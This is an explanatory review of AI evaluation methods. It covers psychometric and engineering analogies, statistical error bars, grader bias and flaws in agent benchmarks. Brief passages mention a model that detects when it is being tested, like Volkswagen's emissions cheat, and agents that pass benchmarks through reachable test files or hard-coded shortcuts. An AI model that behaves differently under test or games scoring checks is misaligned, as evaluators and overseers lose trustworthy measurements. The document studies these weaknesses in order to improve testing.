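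Item response theory, a method from psychometrics, places a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a is ability and b is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and it falls as the questions get harder. An evaluator who knows a model's ability and the difficulty of a new question can then predict how likely the model is to answer it correctly. Psychologists estimate difficulty from how many test-takers get a question wrong, so the shortage of comparable AI models that Burden pointed out makes difficulty harder to estimate for AI.

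Burden recommends another habit of animal psychologists, who hesitate to credit an animal with a higher ability until they have ruled out simpler explanations, a rule known as Morgan's canon. They also fit the experiment to the species. To find out whether newborn chicks understand that a hidden object still exists, researchers let them imprint on a plastic cylinder, which the chicks then followed as they would a parent. An AI system does not imprint, so a tester would first have to find something else that makes it pursue the object.

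### Lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues looked instead to safety engineering in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (March 2025). The paper's contributors included Wallach and staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities. They drew three lessons from older industries.

The first is that tests should reflect what happens in real use, and that testing should continue after release. Aircraft makers simulate a design before anyone flies it, and drug companies test drugs in stages, but some side effects appear only once many people take a drug. In the United States, reports to a public database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The authorities issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

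Industries also had to keep revising what they measured. Car safety at first meant preventing driver error, through licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to whether the car protected its occupants in a crash, and European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to revise their tests similarly. For example, if monitoring showed that a model's code worked but users often misunderstood it, evaluators could add a readability test.

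The last lesson is that good testing requires institutions. The US Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, which led to a federal agency that tests cars and enforces standards. By an official estimate, improvements in vehicle safety saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The other main example is the Food and Drug Administration, which Weidinger and colleagues trace to an act of 1938. They say the agency made possible Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad", volunteers who ate suspect food additives in experiments lasting years. That chronology is wrong, because Wiley began the experiments in 1902, at the Department of Agriculture, and died in 1930. His experiments helped build support for the first federal food and drug law, in 1906, so they better illustrate how publicly funded testing can lead to regulation than how a regulator can make testing possible.

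Weidinger and colleagues call for money, shared testing platforms, auditing tools and more openness from institutions. They do not propose an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, though their examples might suggest one. They also favour standard documentation. More developers reported results for different demographic groups after a template called the model card included a request for them. Testing can be expensive. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the testers use their models for free. A researcher could run an older language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours.

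### Ordinary use or the worst case?

Academics and safety organizations both wanted statistics, repeatable methods and outside scrutiny, and both took lessons from aviation. Like the academics, Apollo Research had worried about choosing a bad proxy, such as a test for violent language that catches only the most blatant cases. A reader of Apollo Research's post argued, much as Burden did, that the guiding aim of a science is prediction. Several of the academic papers share authors, so the agreement among them is less impressive than it looks.

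METR and Apollo concentrated on the most a determined user could get a model to do, and on harms such as cyberattacks and weapons. Weidinger and colleagues instead suggested starting with medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable people. They complained that evaluators study the model and neglect its users. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

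Burden went further and called the focus on "dangerous capabilities" a mistake. Burden argued that the skills that let a model write malware also let it defend a network, and that most people could do serious harm but do not. Burden preferred to study which circumstances and incentives lead a system to behave dangerously. A medical system can also hurt patients by performing poorly or by serving some groups worse than others, and a search for dangerous skills would miss both problems. Burden criticized red-teaming as well. When testers find a fault, the developer retrains the model, and nobody knows what else the retraining changed, so the testing has to start again.

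The criticism is right about hospitals but less convincing about stolen models, because a thief can remove a model's refusals and choose the circumstances in which it is used. Safety researchers had already considered behaviour in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues paired capability tests with tests of a model's inclinations. Wallach and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. Their scheme requires evaluators to specify whether they are sampling typical or adversarial use, and to choose between them according to the decision at hand. Even worst-case testing needs some of the academics' methods, because whether a model could help a novice build a weapon depends partly on the novice, so the test has to include people.

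### Do the borrowed fields fit?

The most detailed objection concerns psychology. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists design a test around a particular population, and they assume that each answer depends on the hidden trait in a stable way:

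X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer to one question, ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, α is a baseline and ε is noise. The test works equally well for two groups only if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers in both groups. This property is called measurement invariance. Researchers can check for it by estimating α and λ separately for humans and for models. If the values differ significantly, the same score does not mean the same thing for a human and a model.

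Without that check, a resemblance to humans can be an accident. Personality questionnaires ask about each trait in both directions, with items such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the first item and 2 on the second, which is reverse-scored. Its average of 3 falls within the range of average scores across traits in one human sample (2.89 to 3.66), so the model looks normal without having expressed any personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and reports that they were a poor guide to how models behaved in related tasks.

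Wallach and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They want AI researchers to borrow social scientists' process for building tests, but warn against reusing the tests themselves. Burden gives the same warning. This answers most of the criticism, but the process is hard to apply to AI because it usually requires a representative sample of whatever is being tested. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them variants of a few originals, and Sühr and colleagues consider it an open question what a representative sample would be.

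Weidinger and colleagues themselves raise the main doubts about the comparison with engineering. A drug is approved for a few uses, but developers deliberately leave a chatbot's uses open. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a person's relationship with a chatbot can change over months. They conclude that evaluators should study behaviour in particular settings. This seems reasonable, but it gives up much of what makes a crash test useful, which is that every car goes through the same procedure.

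Established testing regimes can also fail. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, by Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford, opens with the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions only while being tested. On the road, they emitted about 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed, and the scandal led to a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe (Gal, 2024). Car testing already had decades of standards and regulators behind it. An institution did eventually catch Volkswagen, but institutions alone would not protect AI testers from a model that can detect when it is being tested.

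Hardt (2025) gives the critics a different reply in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, arguing that machine learning already has a working method of its own. Hardt grants that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but argues that rankings do. When researchers retrained the main model designs of the 2010s on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data quite unlike the image benchmark ImageNet, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, a benchmark can help researchers choose the better method even if nobody can define what it measures.

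Sühr and colleagues accept the finding but say it holds only when all the models learn from the same data, which competing companies' models do not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on the philosophy of science to argue similarly that a score alone measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one narrowly defined problem. A ranking is also of little use for the safety policies described earlier, which depend on whether a model has crossed a fixed line. Burden therefore wants evaluators to compare systems with a fixed standard instead of with one another, but admits that this is harder because it requires understanding the ability being tested much better.

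## How certain is an evaluation score?

An error bar shows how much a score could change with other questions or on another run. Error bars are routine in other experimental sciences, but only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistics to compare models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard formulas to language models. It recommends reporting standard errors, adjusting them when questions are related, sampling several answers to each question, comparing models question by question, and working out beforehand how large a test needs to be.

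Miller, who works at Anthropic, illustrates the problem with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon scores higher on MATH (65.5% to 63.0%). Dreadnought scores higher on HumanEval, a test of Python programming (86.7% to 83.6%), and on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages (78.0% to 75.3%). A buyer would probably choose Dreadnought because it wins two of the three tests, and by slightly wider margins.

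### From a score to an error bar

Miller imagines that the questions in a test are a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. The quantity of interest is the average the model would get on the whole supply. Its score on question i has two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's average score if it answered that question again and again, and ε​ᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. With n questions and an average score of s̄, the standard error is

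SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

This is the typical amount by which the average would move if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh questions and answers. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula becomes

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

MGSM has 2,500 questions, so Galleon's 75.3% has a standard error of √(0.753 × 0.247 / 2,500), or about 0.9 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve even if the individual scores do not. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is therefore a 95% confidence interval, and about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the test were repeated many times. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the number of questions is under the square root.

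Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few to publish confidence intervals. Miller thinks some were too wide, because Meta used a formula meant for right-or-wrong answers on scores that allow partial credit. Others were probably too narrow, because Meta treated related questions as independent.

### Questions that come in groups

MGSM's 2,500 questions are really 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German too, so the second answer adds little information. The remedy, which Miller took from the social sciences, is to treat each problem as a cluster:

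SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. It is needed because the variance of a total includes a term for each pair of scores that tend to move together, and the simpler formula leaves these terms out by treating all scores as unrelated. If a model's ten answers to a problem were unrelated, the sum would be close to zero and the error would stay about the same. If they always matched, MGSM would in effect have 250 questions, and the error would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large.

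Miller applied clustered standard errors to results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Clustering raised its standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage. More recent corrections have been larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in games, ran many trials with the same prompt and game. Accounting for these repeated trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1 and the interval for all models together by a factor of 7.6.

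### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also reduce the error by having the model answer each question K times and averaging the results. The variance of the final score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

(Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much the model's true average score differs from question to question, and σ² is the average variance due to luck on a single question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the variance due to luck. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds. To reduce it further, the evaluator needs more questions.

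The evaluator has to average the answers to each question before calculating the error, because counting four answers to each of 2,500 questions as 10,000 independent results would repeat the clustering mistake. If the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the right option as the score. This removes all the randomness from sampling answers, so the question doesn't need to be repeated.

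Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove luck from the score, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. At zero temperature the model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false test with the same even spread of success rates, every question would become a certain success or a certain failure. Var(x) would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling could not reduce it. The average can also shift. If the chances of success were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, zero temperature would raise the expected score from 67% to 75%.

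### Comparing two models

The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their separate errors:

SE_difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Miller gives Galleon and Dreadnought each a naive standard error of 0.9 points on MGSM, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. Dreadnought's lead of 2.7 points is about 2.1 times that, above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The lead therefore looks statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.2 points.

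But these errors ignore the clusters. With them, the errors are 1.6 points for Galleon and 1.5 for Dreadnought, and the error of the difference is 2.2. Part of that is unnecessary, because both models answered the same questions and a hard question tends to lower both scores. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared difficulty. The paired error is

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

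where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. In the example r is 0.37, so the error is √(2.56 + 2.25 − 1.78), or about 1.7 points. The interval now runs from −6.1 to +0.7. It includes zero, so chance could explain the lead. The clusters are what overturn the result, since pairing on its own makes the interval narrower.

| Test | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference, in points | 95% confidence interval |
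|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. Miller's suggestion that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon goes a little far, because an interval that includes zero does not show that two models are equal, and most of the MGSM interval is on Dreadnought's side of zero.

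Pairing requires no extra data if the evaluator has the score for each question. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing works especially well with repeated answers when luck is the larger source of noise, and can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller.

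### How many questions are enough?

An evaluator who wants to detect a difference of δ can calculate the number of questions needed before running the test. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, so δ must be 2.8 standard errors. Writing the standard error in terms of its parts and solving for n gives

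n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the gap between the two models' true average scores on each question. The other two terms are the variance due to chance in each model's scores, divided by the number of answers that model gives per question.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions if luck plays no part and ω² is 1/9, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. Miller mistakenly derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models. That correlation gives an ω² of 1/12, which requires about 730 questions. An ω² of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third, near the bottom of the range Anthropic reports, so 1,000 questions is a cautious figure if luck plays no part.

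Miller also works through the example of a 198-question test, the same size as GPQA Diamond. With one answer per question, the smallest difference such a test can reliably detect is about 13 points. With ten answers per question, it is about 7 points, which is still larger than the gains developers often announce.

### When the test is small

Many newer tests have far fewer than 1,000 questions because experts have to write or check each one. The AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to prepare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that formulas based on the central limit theorem usually make the error bars too small on tests this small.

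The failure is clearest when a model gets all 20 of 20 questions right. Putting a score of 1 into the right-or-wrong formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20), which is zero. The interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 questions can't prove that the model never fails. With 19 right answers, the interval extends to about 105%, which is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues found both errors in real results from a 20-question test of how models use software tools.

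They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value was before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After S successes in N questions, the updated distribution for the success rate is

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

For a score of 20 out of 20, this distribution is Beta(21, 1), in which the probability that the true rate is below p is p²¹. The 95% interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, the values of p at which p²¹ equals 2.5% and 97.5%. Statisticians call it a credible interval because, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside it. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, doesn't require a prior and here runs from 83.9% to 100%.

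Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests for which they knew the model's true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained that rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Miller's clustered formula also failed on small tests. Intervals from a Bayesian calculation that accounted for the clusters contained the true rate as often as they should at every test size they tried.

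The main simulation favours the Bayesian method, because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with models that were much better or worse than the prior suggests. The Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the standard ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that the standard interval is unreliable, especially with few questions and high scores. It finds the Wilson interval much steadier, although its coverage dropped to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 questions and a true success rate of 95%.

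The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller applied the theorem only to tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands, but give no exact cutoff because it depends on the test. They argue that evaluators may as well use methods that work at any size.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, challenges Bowyer and colleagues' advice on comparing two models, using simulations of tests with fewer than 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong scores, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method, produced fewer false alarms and ran much faster. Arawjo also warns against bootstrapping, a popular technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's own results. It understated the uncertainty almost everywhere, which agrees with Bowyer and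 colleagues' findings.

A sound interval cannot make up for too little data. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer compares eight prompts on 20 questions. Picking the highest score leads to the wrong prompt 43% of the time. With proper intervals, the developer avoids that mistake mostly by not naming a winner, and can rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of trials. With 80 questions, the developer can rule it out in 97% of trials.

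### Borrowing information between tests

Adding questions may be too expensive when evaluating AI agents, since a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, presents a statistical framework, with free software, that gets more information from each result. It groups attempts by task, tasks by subject (such as coding or reasoning), and all of these by model, then estimates every level at once.

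In a simple version, a model has a success rate pⱼ in each subject j:

log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) = θⱼ, where θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

The left side converts a rate between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. The subject scores θⱼ come from a bell curve with centre μ, the model's general level, and spread τ, the variation between subjects. The software estimates μ, τ and each θⱼ from the data. A subject's estimate moves towards the general level if it has only a few results, but hardly moves if it has thousands. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against reading too much into a few lucky successes, provided the subjects are related.

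Luettgau and colleagues are partly concerned with safety policies that use a fixed threshold. They imagine a rule under which a model becomes worrying at 25% correct answers, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% dangerous. On a small test, the uncertainty is much larger than that 0.2-point difference. A model that passes 4 tasks out of 20 scores 20%, which is below the threshold, but its Wilson interval runs from 8% to 42%. Under METR's earlier protocol, a model counted as above a threshold if its interval included the threshold. HiBayES provides the interval, but the evaluator decides how to treat such cases.

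AISI's first demonstration of HiBayES combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers mostly reflects the reasoning questions. HiBayES gave an overall score midway between the 47% for coding and the 84% for reasoning. Averaging the two subject scores would give a similar figure without HiBayES. Whether coding and reasoning should have equal weight depends on what the evaluator means by overall performance. A second demonstration compared Claude with GPT-4o, and HiBayES gave much the same differences as conventional tests.

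The third is closer to the problem AISI wanted to solve. It used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four models attempted each task about ten times at different levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A standard statistical model that gives similar tasks the same success rate fits such results badly, so AISI let each task have its own rate. This version fitted better, and the analysis showed that more reasoning effort helped some of the four models.

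Luettgau and colleagues call Miller's methods a useful start but wrongly say the methods require scores that follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem requires only enough independent scores with a finite variance. They are right to object about small samples, and right that simple tests work poorly when scores are grouped at several levels.

They conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is doubtful, because a model tested on very few tasks has such a wide interval that the intervals of many quite different models would fit inside it. Their rule for declaring a difference, that the intervals must not overlap, is too strict. Two equally precise scores would have to be 3.9 standard errors apart, while an ordinary unpaired test requires 2.8. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which offers a Bayesian method for repeated answers,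 has the same rule. The rule makes false alarms rarer but real differences harder to detect.

### Can the grader be trusted?

All these calculations assume that the marks are correct. A language model that marks answers may give higher marks to long answers or to answers from its own model family, and it will repeat that error on every question. Evaluators usually check such a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, but the agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements are random or consistently favour one side.

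In July 2025 AISI published a way to find out. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, follow an imaginary researcher, Florence, who has graded 100 answers from 1 to 10 and wants a language model to take over. She has it grade the same answers and fits the equation

φ = β₀ + β₁X

X is +1 for a mark from the automated grader and −1 for a mark from Florence. The method converts φ, a hidden quality score, into marks from 1 to 10 using cutoffs that it also estimates. The gap between the graders is 2β₁. In the simulated data, this gap is negative and its interval excludes zero, so the automated grader is consistently harsher than Florence.

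A harsh grader barely distorts a comparison between models if it is equally harsh to all of them. Florence can add a term to the analysis for which model wrote the answer, and another for the combination of grader and model, which shows whether the grader favours particular models. A term for length can detect a preference for long answers. The same analysis then compares the models and checks the grader. Florence can also decide in advance what range of differences between graders is too small to matter, and treat the graders as equivalent only if the whole interval falls within that range. This is a better test of equality than the one in HiBayES.

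Dubois and colleagues' examples all use simulated data, so they show how to look for bias but not how common it is. Florence also has to think of a bias before she can add a term for it. Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require this. People mark a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator corrects the overall result by the average gap between their marks and the grader's, whatever caused the gap.

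Arawjo's simulations also show that close agreement with people offers little protection against false findings. On five-point scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9 by several common measures, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. In one constructed example, scores from a grader biased toward long answers showed no benefit from a new, more concise version of a writing tool, although the grader's agreement with human marks was 0.83. After the scores were corrected using 15 human-marked items per version, the new version was ahead by 1.4 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

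The automated marks are still worth having. If N_human is the number of answers that people mark, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between human and automated marks, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

N_human / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_human/N))

human marks. With 50 human marks out of 1,000 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to about 81. Arawjo considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Both approaches depend on the human marks being right.

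### This test, or questions like it?

Miller assumed that evaluators want to know how a model would do on all questions similar to those in a benchmark, but some only want to know how it does on the benchmark itself. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, points out that these two aims require different error bars. It calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy.

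The same average can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions is not a source of error, so Var(x) drops out of Miller's formula and only luck remains. For a test of 198 questions, with ten answers to each and the even spread of success rates used earlier, the standard error is about 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy. A two-point difference could therefore be real on those questions and still give little reason to expect the same on new ones. Most published claims about what a model can do concern new questions, so they need the larger standard error.

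Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of general knowledge). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

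They also fitted generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods that includes AISI's framework. These methods estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA Diamond, they gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The added precision comes from assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, and evaluators can check only some of these against the data.

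The estimates of difficulty are useful in themselves. According to NIST, GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions the models would fail. Either models and people find different questions hard, or the labels are poor guides to what people find hard, too.

NIST also separated random variation in a model's answers to the same question from differences between questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Despite the similar averages, the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. By Miller's formula, adding questions would improve precision more on the table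 test, while repeating questions would improve it more on the logic test.

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that the necessary tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

### Errors that more questions cannot fix

An error bar shows how much a score would vary if the evaluator repeated the test in the same way. Adding questions shrinks the error bar but does not correct a fault that affects every question. On a test of 10,000 independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Anthropic found in 2023 that relabelling the answer options on MMLU could change accuracy by about 5 percentage points, ten times that maximum.

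The supply of similar questions is also hypothetical, so generalized accuracy describes new questions only if the existing ones resemble a random sample of them. AIME problems use easy arithmetic, so an interval computed from them can support a prediction about next year's AIME but not about problems with awkward numbers. If the model saw the questions in training, the interval may not hold even for next year's exam.

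Statistics also can't show that a test measures the right concept. Anthropic's misleading score of 0 for bias on BBQ would have had a very small error bar. Miller takes no position on which tests are worth running, and Arawjo leaves construct validity to other work. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic describes statistics as only one part of a science of evaluations.

For dangerous capabilities, poor elicitation can matter more than any of the errors these formulas measure. METR's raw version of GPT-4 scored 5% on 195 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 3% to 9%. Further training and better tools raised GPT-4's score to 38%.

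## What was wrong with benchmarks for AI agents, and was it fixed?

Tests of AI agents can go wrong in ways that question-and-answer tests can't. A single attempt can cost several dollars, and the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The websites and software a task relies on may change after the benchmark comes out. Often there is no simple answer key, so a program checks the agent's output, such as an edited file or a changed flight booking. If the program checks for the wrong thing, an agent can pass without doing the task or fail despite doing it.

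Since 2024, researchers have documented all of these faults in widely used benchmarks. They have fixed some of the faults, mostly one benchmark at a time, but the best-known fix, SWE-bench Verified, lasted only about eighteen months.

### What does the accuracy cost?

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, July 2024) argued that an agent's accuracy means little unless you also know what the agent costs to run, because a developer can often raise accuracy just by letting the model try again. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from almost 0% on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

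Kapoor and colleagues, from Princeton University, tested the argument on HumanEval's 164 Python problems by comparing three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, with three much simpler strategies. The agents run the code that a model writes and, if it fails some tests, debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on its mistake. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature as it goes, so that later attempts differ more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only after a failure. The team averaged the results over five runs.

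| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as the warming baseline and scored lower. Another elaborate agent, a version of LDB that used a cheaper model for debugging, was better value, scoring 91.0% for $2.19. But the agents' developers had not compared them with baselines such as warming, so nobody could tell whether the gains came from planning and reflection or from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether the elaborate methods help on harder problems. HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well, because an agent can use its example tests to decide when to stop, and much real work provides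 no such signal.

The relevant cost depends on how people will use the system. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, has a model read a book and then answer all the questions at once. Real readers would probably ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the book again for each. Kapoor and colleagues found that, for questions asked one at a time, a system that looks up only the relevant passages was about as accurate as one that reads the whole novel and more than 20 times cheaper. Under NovelQA's procedure, it cost only half as much.

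Their other main complaint was that developers could fit an agent to a particular test. Only 5 of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined held back suitable material for a final check or planned to. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on copies of real websites and held none back. Its leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 points ahead of the next. STeP's developers had hard-coded procedures for specific tasks, including one that used the web address format for a user's profile on the benchmark's copy of Reddit. That was reasonable for their own research, but that procedure would fail if the site changed its addresses, and a company choosing an agent from the leaderboard would have no warning.

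Published results were also hard to reproduce. The copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so agents did worse when the posting tasks came one after another. Many published scores were higher than the best of the team's five reruns. The cost of reruns discourages such checks. The developers of SWE-Agent, a programming scaffold, capped spending at $4 per task, but the original SWE-bench has more than 2,000 tasks, so one full run could still cost over $8,000.

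### Faulty tasks and faulty marking

A year later, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned findings like these into a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They separate two requirements for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the scoring program records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

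Under the checklist's guidelines for task design, developers should clear away anything left over from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment when the benchmark is released. They should also prove that each task is solvable by writing a program that solves it, and investigate odd results from trial runs. For example, if an agent fails easy tasks but passes hard ones, a task may be broken or the agent may have found a shortcut.

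The advice on scoring depends on what the agent produces. A program that searches a reply for the right words must accept synonyms and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. A person must check any software tests, and the share of the code they exercise must be measured. A language model used as a grader must be shown to agree with people. The last part of the checklist covers reporting, including statistical significance and comparison with baselines.

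Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The team also worked out how far newly discovered faults could move scores on five of the ten benchmarks.

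| Benchmark | Where the fault lies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software features) | Task: agents can reach the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline tasks (customer service) | Task and scoring: doing nothing counts as refusing an impossible request | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (computer use) | Task and scoring: live websites changed and broke the success checks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |
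| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Scoring: tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Scoring: loose text matching and an unchecked automated grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

These figures measure different things. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that an AI system had already written. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what an agent with no relevant ability could score, not how far published scores were inflated. An agent that correctly refuses to change a non-refundable ticket, for example, deserves to pass. Still, the do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%, so readers could not treat the GPT-4o score as evidence of skill in customer service. The OSWorld figure is probably near the maximum possible error, because 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) had broken, and the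 score could be that far off only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

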